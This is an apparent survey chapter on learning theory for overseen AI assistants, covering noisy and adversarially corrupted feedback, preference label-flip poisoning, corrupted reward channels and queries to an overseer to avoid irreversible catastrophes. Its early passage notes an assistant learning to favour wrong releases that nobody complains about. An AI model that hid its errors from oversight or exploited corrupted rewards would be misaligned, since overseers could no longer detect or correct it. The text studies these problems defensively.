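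The relation between the proxy and the true loss also has to stay the same. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) cites a result for bandit problems in which the learner sees an intermediate signal at once and the true loss $d$ rounds later. If the signal takes $S$ possible values and the average loss for each value is fixed, the regret is of order $\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})T}$, where $K$ is now the number of options. For ten options, five signal values and a delay of 1,000, this gives about 3,900, compared with 31,800 without the signal. The advantage disappears if an adversary can change how the signal relates to the loss.

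The assistant itself may cause such a change. If it learns from complaints, it will come to favour releases that nobody notices, so a smaller share of wrong releases will lead to complaints, and estimates based on the old reporting rates will understate the harm. To keep the rates up to date, the staff would have to investigate a random sample of all releases, whether or not anyone complained.

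## When corrections are noisy, biased or contradictory

Suppose the staff promptly review all of the assistant's million decisions but give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. The harm from these 20,000 errors depends on their pattern. If the errors are random, the assistant can learn the right rule with about ten mistakes. If the staff are always wrong about one kind of request, the assistant will copy their error and make about 20,000 mistakes. If an attacker chooses which answers to falsify, the guarantee derived below allows about 40,500 mistakes. The right answers may also change over time, so a correction that was right in January may mislead the assistant in June.

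### Random slips

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) proved in *Agnostic Online Learning* that no learner can guarantee expected regret below $\sqrt{dT/8}$ in the agnostic case, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. Their adversary moves down a mistake tree, but it presents the case at each level $T/d$ times and chooses each answer by coin toss, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. The adversary then follows the branch for whichever answer came up more often, so some rule gives the more common answer at every level. On average, that rule makes at least $\sqrt{T/(8d)}$ fewer mistakes than the learner at each level, which adds up to at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$ over all $d$ levels. For the records assistant, with ten policy questions raised 100,000 times each, the bound is 1,118, and Hedge's limit of 1,862 is less than twice that.

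The upper bound given earlier for infinite classes is higher than this by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) report that work from 2021 removed this factor, so the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a model that reaches its answer by applying one rule $M$ times in succession. For large $M$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log M}$.

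A much better guarantee is possible if one rule is right and the staff slip at random. Suppose that on every request, independently of the others, they give the wrong answer with probability at most $\gamma < \tfrac12$. Ben-David and colleagues count the assistant's mistakes against the right rule instead of the staff's answers, and prove that the expected total is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

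The algorithm is Hedge with a high learning rate, $\eta = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.02$, each disagreement with the staff divides a rule's weight by 7. When a wrong rule differs from the right one on a request, its weight relative to the right rule falls to a seventh if the staff answer correctly and rises sevenfold if they err. On average, this relative weight is multiplied by $0.98/7 + 0.02\times7 = 0.28$. Let $\Phi$ be the total weight of all the rules divided by the weight of the right one. If the assistant errs with probability $q$ on a request, a share $q$ of the total weight is on rules that are wrong there, so $\ln\Phi$ falls by at least $0.72q$ on average. This logarithm starts at $\ln N$ and cannot go below zero, so the expected sum of $q$ over all requests is at most $\ln N/0.72$.

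| Slip rate | Staff's errors in 1,000,000 answers | Limit on the assistant's expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 10 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 52 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 343 |
| 49% | 490,000 | 34,700 |

The assistant can thus become far more accurate than the people who correct it. Plain halving would discard the right rule at the first wrong correction, which comes on average after 50 requests. For infinite classes, $d\ln T$ replaces $\ln N$ in the bound, and Ben-David and colleagues show that for some classes a number of mistakes of that order is unavoidable.

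The slip rate has to be below one half on every kind of request. Staff who are right 98 per cent of the time but always wrong about the same 2 per cent of requests do not meet this condition.

### A limited number of corrupted corrections

Now suppose that one rule is right but an attacker can falsify up to $C$ of the staff's answers. The right rule then disagrees with the answers the assistant receives at most $C$ times. Hedge, tuned to that limit, disagrees with them at most $C+\sqrt{2C\ln N}+\ln N$ times on average. Each false answer can also hide one real mistake, because the assistant may have agreed with it. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most

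$$2C + \sqrt{2C\ln N} + \ln N,$$

provided the attacker cannot see the assistant's random choice before falsifying the answer to it. This comes to about 2,125 for 1,000 false answers and 40,500 for 20,000.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a short argument that on the order of $C$ mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose that either "approve everything" or "refuse everything" is right, with equal probability. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and reverses the answer if it lands heads, which takes $C$ reversals on average. The answers look like coin tosses whichever rule is right, so the assistant learns nothing from them and makes $C$ mistakes on average, even if it knows $C$.

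In this example, regret computed from the received answers can hide the assistant's mistakes. With $C = 5{,}000$, the assistant makes about 2,500 mistakes that the right rule would have avoided on the genuine answers. But it also agrees with about 2,500 of the false answers, which the right rule would have contradicted. These cancel, so its measured regret relative to the right rule is close to zero.

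With bandit feedback, a few false reports can do lasting harm, because many algorithms permanently drop an option that seems to do badly. Gupta, Koren and Talwar's algorithm keeps trying such options occasionally and bases its estimates only on the most recent period, so old corruption loses its influence. With $K$ options, total corruption $C$ adds at most order $KC$ to the regret, and the algorithm does not need to know $C$.

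Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study learning from comparisons between two answers when an attacker can reverse the person's choice. The attacker sees both answers and the true choice before deciding whether to reverse it. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, the algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds with $C$ reversals is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Both terms also grow if the curve that links rewards to choices is nearly flat in places. With ten features and a million rounds, 1,000 reversals double the bound from 10,000 to 20,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, because a reversed choice there would distort its estimates most.

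The designers have to choose a tolerance for reversals in advance. If the attacker exceeds it, the regret can be linear in $T$. But a higher tolerance increases the regret bound even if nobody falsifies anything.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, honest errors that become smaller with practice do no less harm than an attack of the same total size. If the total error grows as $T^\rho$, regret must be of order $d\max\{\sqrt T, T^\rho\}$ in either case.

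### Standards that change

Suppose the staff follow one rule for a while, then another, and change $S$ times in all. The method described earlier for a single change still works if the designers list every schedule of $S$ changeover points and $S+1$ rules. Tracking regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left[(S+1)\ln N + \ln\binom TS\right]}.$$

If one schedule fits every answer, the designers can use halving instead. The number of mistakes is then at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of schedules.

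| Changes in 1,000,000 requests | One schedule fits every answer: mistakes | No schedule need fit: expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 3,720 |
| 12 | 340 | 10,900 |
| 365 | 8,350 | 53,800 |
| 10,000 | 181,000 | 250,000 |

With twelve changes, the assistant makes at most about 26 mistakes for each period between changes. Ten of these come from the policy questions and the rest from working out when the change happened. Fixed-Share, the algorithm from the repeated assistance game, nearly matches the Hedge bound with only one weight per rule.

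If the number of changes is a fixed fraction of $T$, both bounds are linear in $T$, and no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose the staff toss a coin every ten requests to decide whether to approve or refuse the next ten. The assistant has to guess the first answer in each group, so it makes at least 50,000 mistakes on average in a million requests, while a comparator that changes with the staff makes none.

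Following changes quickly also makes the assistant easier to mislead, because a run of false answers or a bad habit spreading through the staff looks the same to it as a new policy.

### Systematic error

Suppose that 2 per cent of requests come from employers asking to see their workers' sick notes, and the staff wrongly believe that the law allows this. One of the 1,024 rules matches every answer the staff give. Halving then disagrees with the staff at most ten times in a million requests, so it wrongly grants at least 19,990 of the 20,000 employer requests. A supplier who measured regret against the staff's answers could truthfully report no more than ten mistakes.

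Regret measures agreement with whoever supplies the answers, so a better algorithm would adopt the staff's error sooner, and more corrections would only reinforce it. To discover the error, the assistant needs another source of information or an assumption about how the staff go wrong. Two impossibility results formalize this.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent whose observed reward in each state may differ from the true reward. If every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption differs so that the agent sees the same signals. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards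 in the two add up to a constant, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

This assumes that the signals may have no connection with the truth, which is extreme. But Everitt and colleagues also proved a negative result for a much milder problem, in which at most two states give false rewards, most states are good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. In the worst case, with 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes the observed reward still loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. The same is true of an agent that uses the observed rewards as evidence about the true ones, for almost any prior beliefs. Each agent settles in the state that looks best, which may be one of the states with false rewards. Since the agent only sees a state's reward while it is there, it gets no evidence against the false signal.

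Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an agent could work out what people value if it knew exactly what they would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns values into actions, biases included. For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose the staff always refuse insurers' requests for information. They may value privacy and act sensibly, or they may value disclosure and always choose the worst action by their own standards. They may even value nothing and refuse out of habit.

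When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that the staff value disclosure and always act against it is about as simple as the explanation that they value privacy. The explanation that they value nothing and just act this way is close to the simplest of all. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

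Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe many human biases in detail. The argument against relying on simplicity does not depend on this conjecture, since a preference for simple explanations already fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

Watching people in more situations does not resolve this ambiguity, although varying the task did resolve the one that Amin and colleagues studied. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designers must supply normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. The earlier guarantees for learning rewards relied on such assumptions, for instance that the demonstrator always picks the best option.

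### How accurate the assumptions must be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that the harm can be large in the worst case but is typically small.

In the worst case, a tiny inaccuracy in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by changing the model's probabilities only in very narrow ranges around the exact actions in the recordings. A real person is unlikely to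 differ from the model in just those places.

They also proved that the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac2c \times \text{the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model},$$

if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. The constant $c$ measures how strongly it curves. Halving the model's inaccuracy then halves the bound. The condition is fairly natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

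Their experiments used three small grid worlds and three versions of a spacecraft-landing game. The simulated demonstrators underestimated the role of chance, cared too much about the near future, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In another test, the researchers trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every case, the inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator, and no small inaccuracy caused a large error.

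This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. With ten weights to infer, a small bias can be mistaken for a genuine preference in more ways. The result also applies only to models that are nearly right, so it doesn't cover an assistant that wrongly assumes the staff know the law.

### Overseers who disagree

If a hospital asks three reviewers about the same request, and each errs independently on 2 per cent of requests, the majority is wrong on only about 0.12 per cent. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result that does not need independence. If an agent can learn about each state's reward from more than $2q$ different vantage points, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, a majority vote always gives the true reward. One vantage point known to be reliable is also enough. The agent can then achieve sublinear regret, but their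 bound on the time it needs to explore is about 42 trillion steps for an environment with 100 states, two actions and at most ten steps on average between any two states.

By the same reasoning, five reviewers are enough if no more than two are wrong about any request. If all five share the mistaken belief about sick notes, they will all vote for the wrong answer. A lawyer checking a random sample of 150 decisions would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the employers' requests, so one reviewer with different training may help more than several extra reviewers with the same training.

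Reviewers may also disagree because they want different things. If the hospital assigns reviewers at random and 60 per cent of them would refuse a certain kind of request, the assistant can treat the other 40 per cent's answers as random slips. The earlier theorem then applies, and the assistant learns the majority's answers with at most 343 mistakes. But counting every minority answer as an error is a decision about whose views matter, not a mathematical result.

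Even following the majority on every question may produce a policy that no reviewer supports. Suppose one reviewer would refuse only insurers, another only employers and a third only relatives. Two out of three would approve each kind of request, so the assistant learns to approve all of them, which all three reviewers oppose because each would refuse one kind. Comparisons between answers can conflict similarly, as the cycle of three letters showed.

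### Raters who answer strategically

Reviewers who know that their answers train the assistant may exaggerate. Suppose relatives make 100,000 requests, and the assistant must learn one answer for all of them. One reviewer handles 40,000 and thinks half should be refused, but would rather the assistant approve every request than refuse every request. The other reviewers refuse 80 per cent of the remaining 60,000. If everyone answers honestly, there are 68,000 refusals, and the assistant learns to refuse. If the one reviewer approves everything, there are only 48,000 refusals, and the assistant learns to approve. By changing 20,000 answers, the reviewer causes about 36,000 extra mistakes, judged by everyone's honest answers, which is close to the $2C = 40{,}000$ that the corruption bound allows.

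For some questions, the hospital can remove reviewers' reason to exaggerate by using the median of their proposals instead of the average. Suppose five reviewers propose cutoffs of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a sensitivity scale that ends at 100. If the assistant uses the average, the last reviewer can move the cutoff from 50 to 56 by proposing 100. If it uses the median, proposing 100 leaves the cutoff at 50, and proposing less than 50 would move it further from what that reviewer wants. Even if two of the five lie together, the median stays within the range of the three honest proposals. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and this method only works when the question is a single number and each reviewer wants the result as close as possible to their own proposal.

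Developers who train on stored comparisons usually cannot redesign the question. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that a strategic attacker has reversed at most $K$ of the comparisons used for DPO training. For a simple class of models, the effect of a reversal on each training step depends only on the two answers, not on the model's current state. Developers can therefore calculate in advance which reversals would do the most harm, without knowing which ones happened.

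One of their methods removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible effect, and another gives them less weight. Both limit how much the trained model can differ from one trained on the honest judgments, as long as training stays within a bounded region. The limit has one part for the reversals that remain and another for the honest information lost. The second part applies even if nobody lied, because the methods discount the comparisons between the most dissimilar answers, whoever made them.

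## When a single mistake cannot be undone

In the cases so far, the assistant could learn from a mistake and do better afterwards, even when corrections were late or unreliable. Some mistakes leave it no chance to do better. If the assistant sends the whole archive to a thief, the staff can correct its rule but can't get the files back.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose that on its first day the assistant must choose one of two companies to store a copy of the archive. One is honest and the other is run by thieves, but the assistant has no way to tell in advance which is which. Giving the thieves the archive would make every later decision worthless, as in the earlier example of a thief's request. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever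 and the other to low reward forever.

As in the proof about policy regret, choosing at random does not solve the problem. The company that the assistant is more likely to choose may be the dishonest one, so in the worst case the assistant loses at least 500,000 out of a possible 1,000,000 on average. Learning does not help, because the only experiment that would reveal which company is dishonest also does the damage. Storing no copy with either company may be no better. If that is safe but halves the value of every decision, an assistant that always does it also loses 500,000 compared with choosing the honest company.

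Most regret bounds for MDPs don't account for irreversible mistakes. Some require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and some return it to the start after each episode. Others, like external regret, ignore the lasting effects of the agent's past errors, so an agent stuck in a terrible state has no further regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state that forces linear regret a trap, and points out that algorithms built for such bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. An assistant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a ruinous action on each request would take 1,000 requests on average to reach its first one.

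The assistant has to get the missing knowledge from somewhere else. If a member of staff knows which company is honest, one query is enough. But the assistant must recognize which decisions to ask about without asking about nearly all of them.

### Kosoy's delegative learning

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent doesn't know how its environment works or what the reward is, but the overseer knows both. In any round, the agent may let the overseer choose the action and observe the choice. The overseer may sometimes choose badly, but must become more careful about traps as the agent plans further ahead.

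Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. One leads to a trap, one is useless and one earns a reward of 1. For a horizon of $T = 10^6$ rounds, ignoring constants, the overseer must choose the trap with a probability of at most about $e^{-10{,}000}$, but need only prefer the rewarding action to the useless one by about 1 per cent. Acting alone, this overseer earns about half the possible reward. The agent lets the overseer choose for the first 10,000 or so rounds (on the order of $T^{2/3}$), then repeats the overseer's most common choice. It earns nearly all the possible reward and adds almost no risk of its own.

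Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, asked less of the overseer. In this version the agent can see the reward, and the overseer only has to be "sane", which means two things in every state:

- The overseer never takes an action that loses value in the long run.
- The overseer takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$.

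The regret bound is weaker, of order $T^{3/4}$ rather than $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy also allows for corrupt states, where the overseer's choices and the reward signal stop being reliable, for instance because someone has deceived or replaced the overseer. This requires the overseer to avoid actions that could lead to such states.

The 2019 paper gives an explicit algorithm for MDPs with finitely many states. It starts with $N$ hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the overseer behaves, and then works as follows:

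1. Pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check the other hypotheses. If any of them implies that the overseer would never take this action, let the overseer decide.
3. After each round, update the probabilities and delete any hypothesis that falls below a threshold $\eta$.

As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent takes only actions that the overseer might take, and a sane overseer never enters a trap. Queries are rare in the long run because each one tends to provide evidence about which hypothesis is right. If the agent never deleted hypotheses, one far-fetched hypothesis could make it ask forever. But it may also delete the true hypothesis, with a probability of order $\eta N$.

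Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. For a horizon of a million, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, or 31,600, and the number of queries is of order $T^{1/4}$, or about 32. However, the regret bound also contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$. With 1,024 hypotheses, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about $10^{20}$ rounds, even if non-fatal mistakes lose no reward.

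### What Kosoy's regret bound covers

In a comment on the "merely sane" paper, Michael Cohen objected that one of its proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. He thought the result therefore applied only to ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always return to any earlier state. Such MDPs have no traps, so the result would add little.

The objection seems mistaken. A trap is a state the agent can reach but cannot leave, so excluding states it can never reach does not remove the traps. Cohen's own later paper with Hutter, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), supports this reading, since it describes Kosoy's 2019 bound as one for non-ergodic MDPs.

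A commenter on the first 2017 paper objected that an overseer who chooses every action with some positive probability will sometimes choose a trap. If this leads the agent into a trap with probability $p$, its regret is at least of order $pT$, which is linear in the horizon $T$. Kosoy replied that this argument assumes a fixed policy run over ever longer horizons. In delegative learning, both the agent's policy and the overseer's depend on the horizon, and $p$ falls as the horizon grows. If $p$ fell as $T^{-1/4}$, for example, it would be 3.2 per cent for a million requests and 0.56 per cent for a billion.

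This answers the mathematical objection but limits what a hospital could conclude. The guarantee covers only a horizon that the designers choose in advance, so an assistant set up for a million requests has no such guarantee over a billion. In the first version, a longer horizon also requires a more careful overseer, and the theorem does not ensure that the staff will be that careful.

Kosoy also acknowledges that sanity is an unrealistic demand on people. A sane overseer never loses long-term value, and so must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. Suppose an intruder is copying the archive and the loss grows with every minute of delay. A sane overseer would have to know the right countermeasure immediately, so the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that the hospital bought because its staff couldn't handle such attacks.

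### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen and Hutter do not require a finite number of states. Their agent has a countable list of models of the world, each with a probability, and is deliberately pessimistic. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, and follows the policy with the best worst-case value among them. Suppose the assistant is considering whether to connect the archive to a research network:

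| Model of the network | Probability | Value of connecting | Value of not connecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe but slow | 36% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Open to thieves | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.95$, the two safe models are enough, so the worst case for connecting is 0.9 and the assistant would connect. With $\beta = 0.99$, it must also include the third model, so it would not connect.

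A pessimistic agent explores very little, so it also needs an overseer. In each round, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the overseer according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the overseer would do. If the result exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the overseer act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent doing this tends to zero, and that in the limit its policy is at least as good as the overseer's.

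They also prove that the agent probably respects precedent. For any event in a class that the designers choose, a large enough $\beta$ makes the probability that the agent is the first to cause it as small as the designers want. If nobody has ever sent the full archive abroad, the assistant will probably not be the first to do so, even if the designers never thought of this danger. But the guarantee applies equally to harmless new events, and it no longer covers an event once the overseer has caused it.

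The performance results have no rate, so they don't limit the number of queries in the first million rounds. They also compare the agent with the overseer starting from the agent's current position, which leaves out any damage the agent has already done. Computing the probabilities is intractable in general.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply similar caution to imitation. Their imitator needs only models of the overseer, not a model of the world. A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of all models at least as likely as itself. The imitator takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it queries the overseer, who then picks the action.

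Suppose that one plausible model predicts that the staff would approve a request with probability 0.9, and another predicts 0.6. The assistant takes each action with the lower of the two predicted probabilities, so it approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks the staff with the remaining 0.3. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the probability that the assistant takes an action unaided never exceeds the probability that the staff would take it. Cohen and colleagues use this to limit the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the overseer in charge throughout. Their result holds even if the environment never resets and the overseer chooses at random.

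One experiment tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients according to their tastes. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong pattern. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Three eighths of the steps involved a recommendation, so it made queries on roughly 4 per cent of real decisions. The true model was included by design, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$, far below that model's initial probability of about two in a million. For a real overseer, the designers would have to guess how improbable the true model might be.

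### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues dropped the list of probabilities and changed what the agent tries to achieve. In each round the agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. Its payoff, $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

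$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A tiny risk per round can make this product small. If every decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the hospital has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million requests without one. Yet the shortfalls add up to just 1, which would be an excellent result for ordinary regret.

Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the action that the overseer would take on input $x$. Plaut and colleagues measure regret on a logarithmic scale:

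$$R_T = \ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A regret of 0.1 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 per cent, of the overseer's. Total regret therefore has to tend to zero as $T$ grows, not just grow sublinearly. This is possible only because the designers choose the agent's settings for a given $T$, and make it take smaller risks in each round when the period is longer.

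The agent never sees its payoffs, since nobody observes the probability of a disaster that did not happen. It learns only from queries, which show it the overseer's action for the current input.

To generalize from these answers, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

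In words, an action that the overseer would take in a similar case is nearly as safe as the right action in this one. The paper's example comes from reading X-rays: if a 3 mm spot needs no treatment, then a spot of 3.1 mm in the same place and of the same density probably needs none either. If each request had a sensitivity score between 0 and 1 and $L$ were 1, copying the staff's answer to a request whose score differs by 0.01 could add at most one percentage point to the risk.

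### Why a small share of queries is not enough in general

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the expected number of queries is at most $Q$ and grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret is at least of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}}.$$

This grows without limit, so in the worst case the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe tends to zero, even if the overseer never causes one.

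The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into $f$ equal sections. A coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action is always perfectly safe. The wrong one is also safe at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls steadily to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next, and the learner can't use an answer in one section to infer the right action in another.

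In a section without a query the agent can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action adds $L/(4f)$ to the risk on average, so if most sections have no query the regret is roughly

$$\frac T2\cdot\frac{L}{4f} = \frac{LT}{8f}.$$

With fewer sections, each mistake is more dangerous, but the agent can ask about a larger share of the sections. Plaut and colleagues choose $f = \sqrt{QT}$, which is much larger than $Q$ and much smaller than $T$.

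With 10,000 queries in a million rounds, this gives 100,000 sections with about ten requests each. At least 90,000 sections get no query, and the assistant is wrong on about 450,000 of the 900,000 requests in those sections. With $L = 1$, each wrong decision adds a risk of one in 400,000 on average, so the regret is about 1.1 and the assistant has about a 32 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With only 20,000 sections, the same calculation gives a regret of about 3.1 and a 4 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

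The adversary needs a class of overseer policies that becomes richer as $T$ grows. In the construction, the class's VC dimension equals the number of sections. A guarantee is possible if the overseer's policy comes from a class that ordinary online learning algorithms can learn.

### Hedge, with queries about unfamiliar inputs

For such classes, Plaut and colleagues combine random checks with a test for unfamiliar inputs. The designers choose a number $\varepsilon$, and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. In each round:

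1. Hedge proposes an action, using a finite list of policies that closely approximates the class.
2. With probability $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, the agent queries the overseer and updates Hedge's weights.
3. The agent looks for the nearest earlier input, among those recorded in this step, where the overseer took the action that Hedge now proposes. If none lies within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, it queries the overseer, takes the overseer's action and records the answer.
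4. Otherwise it follows Hedge.

Random checks limit how often Hedge disagrees with the overseer, and the distance test limits how much harm each disagreement can do. If the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, the number of mistakes is at most of order $dT\varepsilon\log T$. Each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$ to the risk, because the overseer took the same action in a nearby case. Multiplying the two and setting $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$ gives regret of order

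$$dL\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

which tends to zero. The number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor and factors for $d$ and the spread of the inputs. The same rates hold for finite VC dimension if the adversary chooses only a distribution that is not too concentrated.

This example uses $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $d = L = 1$ and drops the remaining constants. It assumes that no two inputs are more than 1 apart and that the overseer is almost always safe. In one dimension, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The assistant checks one request in ten, or 100,000 in all, and makes at most about 11,000 further queries about unfamiliar requests. It makes at most about 1,400 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001, so its regret is at most about 0.14.

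Ten dimensions are too many for this method. The random checks alone come to about 720,000, and the bound on queries about unfamiliar requests adds another 520,000, so the hospital might as well decide every request itself. The regret bound is about 7.4, so the assistant's guaranteed chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than a thousandth of the overseer's. "Nearby" now means within 0.27, though inputs are never more than 1 apart.

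In the follow-up paper that named the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues reduced the number of checks. Because the overseer's policy belongs to the class, some policy in the class fits every answer, and the agent can use a method with a mistake bound. As checks become rarer, the limit on mistakes then grows as $1/p$, compared with $1/p^2$ in the earlier analysis.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
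|---|---|---|
| Random checks, first algorithm | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret, first algorithm | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| Share of the overseer's chance of avoiding catastrophe | 87% | 0.06% |
| Random checks, follow-up | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Regret, follow-up | 0.44 | 7.4 |
| Share of the overseer's chance of avoiding catastrophe | 64% | 0.06% |

The follow-up thus needs a third as many checks in one dimension, in exchange for a greater risk.

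### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A hospital also wants its assistant to be useful. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward in MDPs where some actions are irreversible, the number of states may be infinite and the agent gets only one attempt. Regret is the overseer's expected total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately for $T$ rounds from the same starting state. If the overseer reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the regret is $T-1$.

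The algorithm stays the same. For the proof, they add and subtract the reward that the overseer's actions would have earned in the states the agent reached. This splits the regret into two parts:

- **Worse actions.** In its own states, the agent sometimes acts differently from the overseer. The number of mistakes limits this loss.
- **Worse states.** The agent's past actions may have led it to states that the overseer would have avoided.

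To bound the loss from worse states, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the probabilities of reaching each next state. Copying the overseer's action from a nearby state changes these probabilities only slightly. The total change over all rounds is at most the regret from the catastrophe problem, and a divergence can reduce the total reward by at most $T$ rounds' worth, so the loss from worse states is at most $T$ times that regret. The regret from the catastrophe problem therefore has to tend to zero, since any fixed amount multiplied by $T$ would grow linearly.

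The reward regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$. In one dimension, with constants dropped as before, it is about 440,000 over a million requests, and it falls to 1 per cent of $T$ only after about $10^{14}$ requests. The result shows that learning in such an environment is possible, but it offers the hospital little protection. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because listing the policies takes too much computation. They suggest that an initial set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries.

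### Abstaining without an overseer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that cannot ask anyone for help. The agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and in each round it either commits to that policy or abstains. The reward is always zero for abstaining, while for committing it is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The agent observes the reward for committing, with some noise, only if it commits. This reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one fully familiar point, the origin. Inputs come independently from one distribution.

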